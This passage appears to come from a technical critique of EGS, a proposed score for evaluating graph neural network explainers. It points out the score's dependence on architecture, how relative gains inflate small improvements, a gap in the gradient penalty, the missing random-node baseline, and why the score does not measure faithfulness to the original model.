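Those negative scores also show that EGS depends on the GNN design. All four designs used the same annotations, which helped graph attention networks but harmed GIN. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the expert annotations may be incomplete, or that GIN relies on structural information that the guidance disrupts. Either way, the score depends on both the explanation and the network, so comparing explainers requires using the same network.

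Relative gains can also exaggerate small improvements. An increase from 52.0% to 57.2% and one from 90% to 99% both give an EGS of 10%, though the first model is barely better than guessing between two classes. EGS depends on the ordinary GNN's absolute performance because it divides by it, although Zhang and colleagues claim that the score evaluates an explainer separately from that performance. In the setting with the highest EGS, 10.58%, the appendix shows that guidance also lowered balanced accuracy on unshifted data from 0.69 to 0.59.

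The penalty, too, has a gap, because it constrains only confident predictions. With two classes, the inner sum in the loss equals (1 − 2p)∇_v z, where p is the probability of one class and z is its log-odds. When p is 0.5, the prediction is undecided and the sum is zero, however strongly an irrelevant node affects the output.

None of the ten conditions used randomly chosen nodes as the explanation. A gradient penalty makes a GNN less sensitive to its input in general, which might improve transfer even if the protected nodes were arbitrary. Comparison with a random selection of the same size would show how much of the gain depends on which nodes the explainer chose.

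Even a perfect version of EGS would not measure faithfulness to the original model. Suppose the original model recognizes houses by the trees they are attached to. A faithful explainer returns the tree, so the new GNN learns to rely on trees and the explainer scores low when the bases change. An explainer that ignores the model and always returns the house scores high. That ranking suits a chemist, but an auditor of the original model would prefer the explainer with the low score.
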